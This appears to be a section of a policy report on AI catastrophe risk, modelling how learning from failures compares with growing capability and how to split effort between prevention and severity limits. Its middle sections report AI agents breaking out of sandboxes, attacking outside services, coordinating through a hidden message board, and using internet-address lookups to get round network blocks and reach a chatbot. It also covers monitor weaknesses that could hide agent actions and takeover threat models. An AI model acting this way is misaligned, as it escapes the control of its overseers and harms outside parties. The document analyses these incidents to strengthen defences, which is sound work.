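Suppose the first serious failure has a 5 per cent chance of being unrecoverable, and each failure that society survives cuts the next chance by a fifth. The chances are then 5 per cent, 4 per cent, 3.2 per cent and so on, which add up to 25 per cent. Because that total is finite, society may survive for ever. Multiplying 0.95 by 0.96, 0.968 and all the later survival chances gives a 78 per cent chance that it does. Nearly all the danger comes in the first ten failures, which 80 per cent of histories survive. If society learns nothing and the chance stays at 5 per cent, only 8 per cent of histories survive 50 failures, and none survive for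 ever.

The learning also has to continue. If it stops after ten failures, each later failure has about a 0.5 per cent chance of being unrecoverable. The chance of surviving 50 failures is then 64 per cent, and it keeps falling with each further failure.

Growing capability has the opposite effect, because a stronger system's failures can do more harm. The table keeps the starting chance of 5 per cent and the cut of a fifth, and adds a rise in that chance between one failure and the next.

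| Rise between failures from growing capability | Net change in the chance | Survive 10 failures | Survive 50 failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Falls 20% each time | 80% | 78% |
| 10% | Falls 12% each time | 74% | 66% |
| 25% | None | 60% | 8% |
| 30% | Rises 4% each time | 54% | 0.02% |

A rise of 25 per cent cancels the learning exactly, and any larger rise is eventually fatal. The four cases look similar for the first ten failures and very different by the fiftieth, so a society that has survived ten failures can't tell from its survival alone which case it is in.

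Nobody knows the real figures. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models the monthly chance of an irreversible loss of control as rising with capability and falling as safety knowledge grows, but acknowledges that nobody has measured how much safety research reduces that chance. The table also assumes that lessons from weaker systems apply to stronger ones, which Yudkowsky disputes in his argument about the first critical try.

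### A climb to Armageddon

In *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, the philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2025) argue that under certain assumptions safety measures make things worse. They imagine watching a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks for chalk. The chalk would help her climb higher but wouldn't prevent the fall, so it is better to refuse and let her break a few bones.

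Their argument about AI has four premises:

- A safety failure is certain to happen. By a failure they mean an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
- The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the outcome to be.
- Safety measures increase the expected power of AI at its first failure.
- People shouldn't do something if they expect it to make things worse.

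If all four premises are true, people should not try to make AI safe. Cappelen and colleagues call this conclusion counterintuitive and ask anyone who rejects it to say which premise is false. They exempt ordinary precautions such as sterilising surgical instruments, which don't make the instruments more dangerous over time.

The learning model can reproduce their result. Suppose growing capability raises the chance that a failure is unrecoverable by 10 per cent a year, and each survived failure still cuts it by a fifth. With a failure every two years, the chance falls by about 3 per cent from one failure to the next. If prevention halves the frequency, capability grows for four years between failures, and the chance rises by 17 per cent each time. If both societies start at 5 per cent, the one with fewer failures has a 69 per cent chance of surviving the first 20 years, compared with 64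 per cent for the other. Its chance of surviving 40 years is 30 per cent, compared with 47 per cent for the other.

This calculation assumes that people learn only from serious failures. If they also learn from tests, near misses and minor incidents, preventing serious failures slows learning less, and the disadvantage shrinks or disappears. The calculation is a reason to study minor failures, but it doesn't justify letting serious ones happen.

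Severity limits attack the second premise, that a more powerful AI does more harm when it fails. Cappelen and colleagues call this reply Mitigation and compare it to putting a net under the climber. They have three objections:

- The limits depend on people, rules and devices that are all fallible, so their reliability has a ceiling.
- Undoing harm takes far more precision than causing it. Anyone can make a ripple in a pond by throwing a rock, but smoothing it out again is very hard.
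- Even if the limits keep pace with the growing danger on average, they will sometimes fall behind by chance, and each lapse will do more damage than the one before.

The objection about precision applies much more to repair than to limits set in advance. A $250,000 cap on what an account can pay out works without undoing anything. The other two objections are serious. They amount to the claim that the fraction of failures a limit fails to contain never reaches zero and may grow with capability. If so, a limit gives society time, which it has to use to improve the limit.

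These objections show only that severity limits may be insufficient. Cappelen and colleagues argue that limits can also do harm by changing when failures happen. A limit that delays a failure gives AI time to grow stronger first. A limit that only makes the timing more variable is also harmful on average, because late failures do much more damage than early ones. In both cases, the limit does net harm only if its effect on timing outweighs the direct reduction in damage. They accept that some measures make failures both less likely and less severe, such as handles on the rock face that help the climber avoid falling and slow a fall if one happens. They object to ordinary mitigation only when it encourages faster development. That exception matters in practice, because a developer with a strong sandbox may feel safe running a more dangerous model inside it.

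In a forum discussion of the paper, one commenter asked whether it assumed its conclusion. That is a fair challenge to the premise that failure is certain, but if exposure is permanent, a failure that kills 10,000 people is close to certain given enough time. A defense of severity limits therefore has to reject the second premise. Another commenter said that the safety measure many people propose is a pause in development. A pause delays the next failure without making AI stronger in the meantime, so the third premise is false for it, provided that other developers pause too.

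Cappelen and colleagues also consider the reply that failures teach people how to avoid later ones. They answer that if safety measures make one climb worse, they make every climb worse. This assumes that the climbs are independent, but learning from one climb changes the next. Their doubt that institutions can apply lessons as fast as AI develops is better founded, and the table compares those two speeds.

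### Whether a warning will come, and whether anyone will heed it

A related proposal is to use AI accidents to win support for a ban on research into dangerous systems. Sterri and Skjelbred, in *Automation and Its Discontents*, doubt that it is permissible to accept more accidents for a political goal that may not be achieved. They also doubt that the proposal would work. People who profit from AI can describe a small accident as a fixable glitch, while a very large one may come too late. A dangerous system might also behave well until it is strong enough to win, so no accident would happen in time. In their reply, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne say that they don't support causing or allowing accidents. They want people to be ready to use an accident to change policy when one happens. Any government could prepare by drafting rules and identifying the necessary legal powers beforehand.

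*Will there be warning shots?*, on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, is the most pessimistic. It argues that a superintelligent system would not make a clumsy mistake that let people stop it, so any disaster that serves as a warning will almost certainly involve a much weaker system. People could then wrongly conclude that fixing the weaker system had solved the problem. *Preparing for a warning shot* gives two reasons to expect clumsy takeover attempts first. Developers often retrain and replace their models, so a model that expects to lose its current goals may act before it is strong enough to succeed. Models are also very good at some things and bad at others. The agents that attacked Hugging Face showed this unevenness when they broke into another company's servers but misunderstood how their own test was scored. They weren't attempting a takeover, so the attack is weak evidence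 about how one would begin.

People still have to recognise a disaster as a warning. According to *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, they will do so only if they already understand AI in a way that gives the event meaning.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic changed in 2026

OpenAI called the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot". The agents had also broken into four other services, which the company didn't name, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI's response is a useful test of whether it learned from the failure. In August, its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model's successful attempts at tasks, for the latest models it intended to release. The company's largest planned training run stayed on hold.

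OpenAI also required stronger isolation for the code that models write and run, and it redesigned its networks so that breaking into one service would not be enough to reach the internet. It extended monitoring to all reinforcement learning and testing in which its more capable models use tools. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. The company estimates that the monitoring uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the work it monitors.

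OpenAI made these changes partly because of the attack and partly because it had early evidence that its next model, Astra, might have critical cyber capabilities. The company described the measures as part of a broader tightening of standards, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It is impossible to say how much OpenAI would have done without the attack.

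Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* describes how an agent in a training run got past the network restrictions again on September 20. The agent had to identify a person from clues in a blog post, using only a stored copy of the web. When its searches failed, it tried to contact a public chatbot, but the network blocked the request. It then found that the system for looking up internet addresses could still reach the outside world, and used it to pass questions to the chatbot. After one test question got a correct answer, it sent 18 more, most containing clues from the task.

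Monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026). The run should then have stopped automatically, but it didn't, and staff were confused about whether it was meant to. They stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer had acknowledged the alert. Under the August rule for top-priority alerts, they would have had 30 minutes to clear the alert or pause the run.

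OpenAI then paused all other training, testing and use of tools for its most capable models, and abandoned training of the model involved. Reuters (2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, added that the company had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in tests.

Detection time had fallen from eleven days in July to about 15 minutes, and the September incident did much less harm. But the company had an alert and let the agent continue, as it had in June, and agents again found a way out that nobody had checked. OpenAI's safety case for the run had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet.

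OpenAI's next step was better designed than its July repair of the shared software service. Before it resumed training on October 1, it had teams of its own agents try to escape from the new environments. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found unknown software flaws and configuration mistakes that let them leave their sandboxes, reach the internet and communicate between tasks that were supposed to be isolated. OpenAI says it repaired these weaknesses. The exercise looked for routes that no agent had yet used in a real incident, so the company could learn more from it than from the incident itself.

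METR and Redwood Research reported in October that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had since fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

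Anthropic responded similarly to its own incidents. In August it reported that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Its first review missed one case, which shows that a company can learn only from the incidents it finds.

The pauses themselves gained very little time. If growing capability raised the danger by 10 per cent a year, an 11-day pause would avoid an increase of about 0.3 per cent. The value of the pauses depends on what the companies repaired during them.

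### How learning goes wrong

People can't learn from incidents they don't hear about. According to OpenAI's account, the leaders who handled its July outage repaired a software service without knowing that agents were using it to cooperate through a message board, although another team had seen the board in use. Information can fail to reach outsiders too. By October the company had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, much of which it found only because the Hugging Face attack prompted a search. Sam Altman, its chief executive, promised to be as transparent as possible, but said other companies would decide whether to disclose flaws that OpenAI's agents had found in their systems, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*.

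Since 1976, pilots and air traffic controllers in the United States have been able to send confidential reports of near misses and mistakes to NASA, which doesn't regulate them. Someone who promptly reports an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty. California's Senate Bill 53 requires developers of the largest AI models to report critical safety incidents, but most of the cases it lists involve death, injury or a catastrophic risk. Such a law would miss many of the small failures that offer lessons with the least harm. A confidential system like aviation's could collect them, though developers might still leave out their most embarrassing failures.

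People also get used to small failures. Seals on the space shuttle's booster rockets were damaged on several flights before 1986, and NASA came to accept this because every shuttle had returned safely. That January a seal failed and the *Challenger* broke up, killing its crew of seven. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance. Seventeen years later NASA lost the *Columbia* after foam from the fuel tank struck its wing. Earlier flights had survived foam strikes too. An organisation can therefore learn that one part is dangerous and still forget that surviving damage does not prove the damage is safe.

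One commenter on *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* sees the same mistake in discussions of the Cold War, where people treat the many near misses as proof that nuclear war was never likely. Ten near misses without a disaster show, with 95 per cent confidence, only that the chance of disaster in each was below about 26 per cent. The right response to a near miss is to ask what prevented a disaster and whether it would work again. The Hugging Face attack stopped partly because many of the agents' runs happened to end.

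The most common mistake may be to repair only the last failure. In the learning model, a fix that closes one of many routes might cut the chance that the next failure is fatal by 1 per cent instead of 20 per cent. The chance of surviving 50 failures would then be about 13 per cent, only slightly better than the 8 per cent with no learning. Blocking the route that an agent used in September was necessary, but agents will look for others.

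A broader lesson would address why agents look for a way out. In the test that led to the July attack, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. The September agent's search tool kept returning irrelevant results. Both incidents began with agents that couldn't finish a task by permitted means and didn't give up. Letting an agent report that a task seems impossible, and rewarding it when that is true, might prevent failures that take many different routes. In September, training already penalised looking for a way out, but penalties alone did not prevent the incident.

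OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* describes a more useful response to a smaller case. During limited internal use, a model built for long tasks misbehaved in ways that existing tests had not covered. The company paused access, turned the failures into new tests, began monitoring whole sequences of actions and then restored limited access. The new tests can catch the same failures in later models, even after the people who remember the incident have left, but they don't cover kinds of failure that nobody has seen yet.

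### Records that would show whether learning works

The number of recorded incidents can rise because people are looking harder. Suppose a developer has 100 real incidents in one year and detects 40 per cent of them, then has 60 the next year and detects 80 per cent. The recorded number rises from 40 to 48, although the true number fell by 40 per cent. To correct for this, the developer could stage harmless incidents without telling the monitoring team and record the share that the team notices. It should also record how many agents ran and for how long, since twice as many runs will probably produce more incidents.

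Each incident report should give the time from the start to the first alert, the time from the alert to the stop, the harm done and what ended the incident. Those two times show that OpenAI's detection improved between July and September, while it remained slow to stop incidents. Reports should also classify causes using a common list, such as a shared service, a mistaken setting, a task with no solution or an alert that staff dismissed. If the same cause keeps returning through different technical routes, the fixes are too narrow.

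Some warning signs appear before any incident. When OpenAI reviewed old records after the attack, it found that agents had increasingly probed network settings and communicated without permission during a training run that contributed to the model most responsible. A developer that tracked how often agents did these things during training could stop the run before the behaviour reached an outside company.

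None of these records shows directly whether learning is outpacing capability. A developer could estimate this by keeping a sealed copy of each environment from which an agent escaped, along with the limits in force at the time, and testing every new model in it. Suppose the old model got past the old limits in 20 per cent of attempts, while the new model gets past the old limits in 30 per cent and the improved limits in 24 per cent. Growing capability has multiplied the escape rate by 1.5 and learning has multiplied it by 0.8, for a combined factor of 1.2, so the developer is falling behind even though its repairs worked. The test measures escapes rather than unrecoverable failures, and a model might deliberately underperform, but it gives separate estimates of the effects of capability and learning.

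The tests should include variations that the fix's designers have never seen, or fixes that cover only the last case will pass. Someone outside the company should choose those variations and publish the results, including the fixes that failed. Outsiders should also check how many of the promised changes are still in force a year later. After a few quiet months, monitoring that uses a fifth as much computing power as the work it watches will look like an easy thing to cut.

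## Dividing effort between prevention and severity limits

Monitoring, spare providers, restoration drills and sealed test environments all draw on the same money, staff and computing power. A planner with a fixed budget has to decide how much to spend on making failures rarer and how much on making them less harmful.

### Three layers of defence

*Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) describes three layers of defence that a risk must get through before it can end humanity. Prevention keeps a catastrophe from starting. Response keeps a catastrophe that has started from becoming global. Resilience keeps some people alive and able to rebuild after a global catastrophe, which is a narrower meaning than the word has had so far in this report. In the survival formula, prevention lowers the frequency of failures, while response and resilience together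 lower the share that are unrecoverable.

Let *c* be the chance that a risk gets past prevention, *g* the chance that it then gets past response, and *e* the chance that it then gets past resilience. The chance of extinction is

*p* = *c* × *g* × *e*

This holds even if the layers are not independent. If *c* is 10 per cent, *g* is 20 per cent and *e* is 5 per cent, *p* is one in a thousand. Halving any one of them halves *p*.

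Planners should therefore compare proportional cuts rather than percentage points. Lowering *c* by one point, from 10 to 9 per cent, cuts *p* by a tenth, while lowering *e* by one point, from 5 to 4 per cent, cuts *p* by a fifth. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues advise asking which of the three chances the available money could halve the most times.

The right division of effort depends on the kind of failure. It is usually hardest to halve the chance of a stage that is almost certain to happen. A large asteroid that hits the earth will almost certainly cause a global catastrophe, so the money should go to deflecting asteroids and storing food rather than to response. Efforts other than prevention would achieve little against an AI takeover. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues note that a deliberate actor can anticipate survivors' plans, so a shelter that protects people from a pandemic may not protect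 them from a hostile AI system. A failure that spreads in many small steps gives people more chances to respond, and acting early is especially valuable if the spread is exponential.

The framework covers only extinction, so it leaves out cases in which people survive but lose authority over their future. The layers also affect one another, and one emergency can disable a measure that would have prevented another. In 1977 two airliners collided on a runway in Tenerife, in the deadliest accident in aviation history. A bomb at another airport had diverted planes there, and they blocked the route that normally kept taxiing aircraft off the runway.

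### Ten units of effort

Spending everything on one layer is usually a mistake because the cheapest improvements come first. Suppose that *x* units of effort on prevention divide the frequency of serious failures by 1 + *x*, and *y* units on severity limits divide the unrecoverable share by the square root of 1 + *y*. The yearly hazard then falls by a factor of (1 + *x*)√(1 + *y*). With ten units to spend, and starting from one serious failure every two years and an unrecoverable share of 2 per cent, the results are:

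| Units on prevention | Units on severity limits | Hazard falls by a factor of | Survival over 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 11 | 91% |
| 7 | 3 | 16 | 94% |
| 5 | 5 | 14.7 | 93% |
| 0 | 10 | 3.3 | 74% |

The best split is where a little more effort would cut the hazard by the same proportion whether it went to prevention or to severity limits. That proportion is 1/(1 + *x*) per unit for prevention and half of 1/(1 + *y*) for severity limits. They are equal when 1 + *x* is twice 1 + *y*, so the best split of ten units is seven for prevention and three for severity limits.

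The best split, seven units for prevention and three for severity limits, comes from invented curves and would reverse if severity limits had the stronger curve. The finding that funding both works well is more reliable than the exact split, because any split that gives prevention between five and nine units cuts the hazard at least 14-fold. A planner who knows the curves only roughly can therefore still do well.

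With a budget of one unit or less, however, the best choice in this example is to spend it all on prevention. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues reach the same conclusion in general: spreading money across the layers is worthwhile only if there is a lot of it. But the relevant budget is the total across all organisations. If others have already put seven units into prevention, an agency with three units should put all of them into severity limits.

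Real curves have to come from studying how particular failures unfold. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) models cyberattacks by estimating each step with and without help from language models, along with the number of attackers and how often each one tries. A defender can use such a model to find the steps that slow attackers down and compare how different defences would affect those steps. The estimates will be rough, but planners who never make them still assume some curve when they divide their effort.

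### Why a longer exposure does not change the split by itself

The probability of surviving *T* years is exp(−*fqT*), so the best plan is the one with the smallest *fq*, whatever *T* is. The split of seven and three is therefore best for both ten years and a thousand, and endless exposure is no reason to give severity limits more of the budget. Over a longer exposure, a worse split reduces the probability of survival by a larger factor. Over a thousand years, that probability is 54 per cent with the best split, 40 per cent with prevention alone and 5 per cent with severity limits alone.

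The best split changes if one kind of measure weakens over time. Suppose prevention works for 20 years, after which dangerous capabilities have spread so widely that it has no effect and failures again come every two years. A planner who must commit the whole budget now and cares about the next century then does best by spending about one unit on prevention and nine on severity limits. That gives a 75 per cent chance of survival, compared with 66 per cent for seven and three. If severity limits stopped working after 20 years instead, nearly all the budget should go to prevention.

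Upkeep matters too. A town has to clear its firebreaks less often than it has to pay its fire watch. Before favouring either kind of measure, a planner should ask how much of its effect would remain after twenty years and what its upkeep would cost.

A planner who can move money later does better still. In the example, splitting the budget seven and three for the first 20 years and then spending everything on severity limits gives a 78 per cent chance of survival. But this assumes that the limits are ready as soon as they are funded, and many take years to build.

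### The case for resilience

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) think preventive measures that restrict AI will weaken in this way. *AI as Normal Technology* compares AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades and remained under human control. They oppose *nonproliferation*, meaning policies that limit who can obtain powerful AI, such as export controls, licences to build models and bans on openly released ones. Many organisations already know how to build capable models, and the cost keeps falling, so enforcement would have to become steadily harsher. Relying on restriction also leaves society exposed if someone steals a model, and it concentrates the market, so more services share the flaws of the same few models.

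They recommend resilience instead, partly because they expect experts to go on disagreeing about AI's dangers. They consider estimates of the probability of catastrophe too poorly grounded to settle the matter, so they look for policies that help, or at least do no harm, if their assumptions turn out to be wrong. They sort these policies into four groups:

- protecting the foundations of democracy, such as a free press and fair labour markets
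- building technical and institutional capacity, for example by hiring experts into government
- measures that help whatever AI becomes, such as early warning systems, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers
- measures that help if AI is a normal technology but could make a superintelligent system harder to control, such as promoting open models and competition between regulators

The fourth group matters most for dividing a budget. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend pursuing it cautiously and being ready to change course. That is reasonable for a subsidy, which a government can withdraw, but nobody can recall an openly released model. A planner who takes the risk of AI takeover seriously can accept all of the first three groups and still reject much of the fourth.

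In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan answer the journalist Derek Thompson, who thinks AI's dangers justify extraordinary government action. They consider an intervention more extraordinary the more it restricts people before anyone has demonstrated harm, burdens people not responsible for the harm, and bypasses the normal lawmaking process. They estimate that openly available models are at most months behind the best ones, so restriction can gain only months.

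Kapoor and Narayanan's best example is software security. Automated tools that find flaws at a scale no human can match have been freely available for years. They came to be used mainly for defense because defenders could use them too and had better access to their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the early years of internet attacks were painful, and that schools, hospitals and power grids remain poorly defended. Restricting the strongest models might help them in the short run.

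Their case is weaker for systems that misbehave on their own. In 2025 they argued that an agent that broke rules to reach its goal would be shut down and redesigned immediately, long before anyone trusted it with important decisions. In June 2026 OpenAI received an alert about its agents and let the tests continue. This shows that a company may not stop a misbehaving system as promptly as their argument assumes, though it doesn't refute their view of AI as a whole.

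*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar case for adaptation, which it defines as reducing the harm from AI capabilities while taking as given which capabilities exist and who has them. It notes that training GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in computing in 2020, and that two years later another company claimed to match its performance for a tenth of that. As costs fall, governments would have to supervise more developers, including smaller ones. Some developers release models without safeguards, and others' safeguards are cheap to remove. Restrictions also block good uses. For example, a model that refuses questions about viruses cannot help people who study disease.

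Adaptation differs from limiting severity. The table applies their framework to spear phishing, in which a criminal sends a convincing, personalized email to steal someone's password.

| Step towards harm | Kind of intervention | Example | Prevention or severity limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone builds or releases the capability | Modifying the capability | Train the model to refuse | Prevention |
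| A criminal uses it | Avoidance | Enforce laws against fraud | Prevention |
| A victim gives up a password | Defence | Filter emails, and give few staff access to sensitive files | Both |
| The criminal uses the password | Remedy | Pay compensation | Severity limit |

So a planner could accept every argument for adaptation and still spend most of the money on prevention, as long as much of that money went to measures outside the AI model. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, a companion post, gives the example of road deaths, which began to fall around 1970 while the number of vehicles kept growing. Speed limits and campaigns against drink-driving made crashes rarer, and seatbelts and airbags made them less deadly.

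Bernardi and colleagues cite an estimate that about 27 per cent of climate finance goes to adaptation. They give no such figure for AI, but they say that work on the more advanced systems concentrates on the models themselves. Developers have little reason to correct this focus because they bear only part of the consequences of the risks they create, according to Bengio and colleagues, who also note that investment in resilience is small relative to the possible harm.

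Gruetzemacher calls resilience politically tractable, unlike a pause in development, but Kapoor and Narayanan's account of why governments neglect resilience suggests otherwise. Resilience needs legislation, funding and cooperation between many agencies, whereas a president acting alone can restrict a handful of companies. A reserve of insulin could go unfunded even though few people object to it.

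### The case for restricting dangerous capabilities

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that for some technologies no amount of defence is enough. It recommends that a capability spread widely if it helps defenders more than attackers. If the capability helps attackers more, the paper argues that governments should restrict it when it can cause a catastrophe, but considers the choice debatable when it can do only local harm.

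They put biological weapons in the last category, because a pathogen copies itself while researchers are still looking for a treatment, and many viruses have no cure. They also put attacks on critical infrastructure there. Power and water companies often cannot interrupt their systems to repair software, or depend on programs whose developer has gone out of business. Defenders also have to find every flaw, because an attacker needs only one. An attack could burn out electrical transformers that take years to replace. They add that after a loss of control, there may be no way to return to a safer configuration.

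They propose restricting access in three ways. Governments would track advanced AI chips through licences, inspections and location checks built into the chips. Developers would protect their models from theft and build in safeguards against misuse. The plan centres on chips because they are physical objects, like enriched uranium, and because the computing power used to train a model predicts its performance well. Kapoor and Narayanan deny that AI has any bottleneck comparable to uranium.

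At any given time, a group with more chips can build a stronger model, so controls on chips keep terrorists behind the leading companies. But the computing power needed to reach any fixed level of capability keeps falling, so controls only delay the point at which terrorists can build a dangerous model. How much the delay helps depends on what people do in the meantime.

Suppose the best models learn to find a certain kind of software flaw, open models can do so four months later, and hospitals take ten months to repair it. Attackers then have six months to exploit it. Restrictions that delay open models by another three months would halve that window, as would a programme that helps hospitals repair flaws three months faster, and doing both would eliminate it. Restriction is therefore most useful when defenders are working quickly, so the two sides' proposals complement each other.

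The same reasoning favours longer and stricter control of capabilities that would help someone build a pathogen, because a vaccine may take years or never arrive. Kapoor and Narayanan would focus on later steps toward an attack, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials. Those measures also make an attack less likely, so the disagreement over biological weapons is largely about which kind of prevention to prioritise.

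*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) presents a theoretical model in which a defender divides a fixed budget between detection, which reduces reversible losses, and prevention, which reduces the chance of a catastrophe. Detection also drives attackers towards targets where the damage is irreversible. Once attackers are capable enough, any spending on detection raises the total risk, so the model gives prevention the whole budget.

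The result assumes that detection's only effect on a catastrophe is to make one more likely. It would not apply to a cap on the catastrophe itself, and the paper also recommends limiting severity by removing the exposures that institutions share. The warning is still useful, because a bank that protects its customers' accounts very well and its settlement system poorly may be steering its most capable attackers to the settlement system.

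### Riskier deployment behind better limits

Better protection can make people take more risks, which economists call *risk compensation*. A 2010 study of NASCAR racing, quoted in Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*, found that mandatory head and neck restraints almost eliminated serious injuries to drivers, but accidents per race increased.

The same could happen with AI. Suppose a company's new containment halves the share of serious failures that are unrecoverable, from 2 to 1 per cent, and the company feels safe enough to run twice as many risky agents. Serious failures now come every year instead of every two years, so the yearly chance of an unrecoverable failure is still 1 per cent. The expected number of recoverable failures in a century rises from 49 to 99, and society has half as long to repair each one. The company's customers and neighbours are therefore worse off,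 even though the containment works as designed.

*Notes on risk compensation*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, shows that the effect can be even larger. In its model, a developer chooses how much capability *C* to deploy, measured by the benefit to the developer. With an amount *S* of safety work, the chance of avoiding a catastrophe is exp(−*C*/*S*). The developer values a catastrophe at *k* less than a world without the system, so it maximises (*C* + *k*)exp(−*C*/*S*). The best choice is *C* = *S* − *k*, or zero if *S* is smaller than *k*.

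If *k* is 1 and *S* is 2, the developer deploys 1 unit of capability and the chance of survival is 61 per cent. If safety researchers double *S* to 4, the developer deploys 3 units and the chance falls to 47 per cent, because the developer accepts more danger in exchange for much greater benefits. If a regulator capped capability at 1 unit, the same safety work would raise the chance to 78 per cent.

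The effect is this strong only if fear of a catastrophe makes the developer deploy far less than it otherwise would. A developer already going as fast as it can cannot speed up in response to safety work, so the work reduces risk as usual. One commenter on the post thought this described AI companies at the time, and the post conjectured that it would change as systems became more dangerous. In 2026 OpenAI paused training and dropped a planned release over safety concerns, so fear now holds back at least one developer. A better sandbox could therefore bring a release forward.

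The post concludes that compensation is probably only partial in most cases, partly because people take time to respond to a safer system. *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*, which describes a tool for studying trade-offs between safety and performance, adds that competition often makes compensation worse. This is a reason to pair each severity limit with a cap on what it could encourage, such as the number of agents a developer may run or the systems those agents may reach. A regulator should lift the cap only after checking that the limit reduces the hazard by more than the extra activity would raise it.

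### People harmed by failures that society survives

A failure that humanity survives can still kill thousands of people. Halving the frequency of serious failures improves the odds of survival as much as halving the share that are unrecoverable, but it prevents more deaths from recoverable failures. Suppose a serious failure happens every two years and a recoverable one kills 1,000 people on average. Over a century, recoverable failures would kill about 25,000 people on average if the frequency were halved, and about 50,000 if the unrecoverable share were halved instead. Survival therefore can't be the only measure, and when plans offer similar odds of survival, planners should choose the one with fewer expected deaths.

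The average death toll can also hide how unevenly the risk is spread. In a country of 60 million people, a failure every two years that kills 1,000 gives each person an average yearly risk of 1 in 120,000. If all the victims come from a million patients whose treatment depends on one AI system, their yearly risk is 1 in 2,000. Britain's Health and Safety Executive treats a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000 as roughly the most that an industry should impose on any member of the public. Applying such a limit to each person would protect these patients, even though the national average is well below it.

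Many of these people will never have agreed to the risk, and some gain nothing from the technology. Short raised this objection to Wildavsky's trial and error. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that a state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. The same principle applies to exposing people to danger. Someone who doubts a developer's assurances can reasonably refuse to be put at risk while the developer learns. So a government owes its citizens a justification for permitting a dangerous deployment, just as it owes the developer one for forbidding it.

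Compensation answers part of the objection. Bernardi and colleagues include it among the remedies for cyberattacks because it spreads the cost, and note that a large enough payment can leave someone who has lost a job better off financially. No payment can do this for someone who has died. If developers pay, reckless deployment also becomes less profitable, which counteracts risk compensation. But Cotton-Barratt and colleagues warn that blame leads people to conceal dangers. A fund that developers finance in proportion to their activity, and that pays victims without requiring proof of fault, would weaken the incentive to conceal them. It would also weaken the incentive to be careful, so contributions should rise for developers that hide or repeat failures.

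Fairness to victims is therefore a reason to shift more effort towards prevention than the survival calculation alone justifies. It is also a reason to prefer severity limits that protect individuals over those that only keep society as a whole functioning. For example, restoring a hospital's records from a backup within a day may not help a patient who needed them within the hour.

### Signs that the division is wrong

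A planner should look for these signs at least once a year and after every serious failure. They suggest that prevention is getting too little:

- Most of the estimated hazard comes from failures that nobody can bound, such as takeover, while most of the money goes to backups and recovery.
- Serious failures become more frequent after a new limit comes into force, by as large a factor as the limit reduced the unrecoverable share.
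- Failures arrive faster than people can repair the damage.
- The same group of people keeps suffering the harm, or victims receive no compensation.

These suggest that severity limits are getting too little:

- Safety depends on a secret or a supply of chips, and nobody has planned for the day a model leaks.
- Openly available models gain dangerous abilities sooner than hospitals, utilities and schools can prepare for them.
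- The last drill failed, or there has never been one, while the prevention budget keeps growing.
- Recorded failures fall, but the estimated hazard stays the same because prevention stops only the mild ones.

The planner probably has no real basis for the division if the shares have stayed the same through several generations of models, or simply match what each department received last year. Another bad sign is that nobody can say roughly how much the next million dollars would reduce the hazard on either side, or what evidence would make them move the money.
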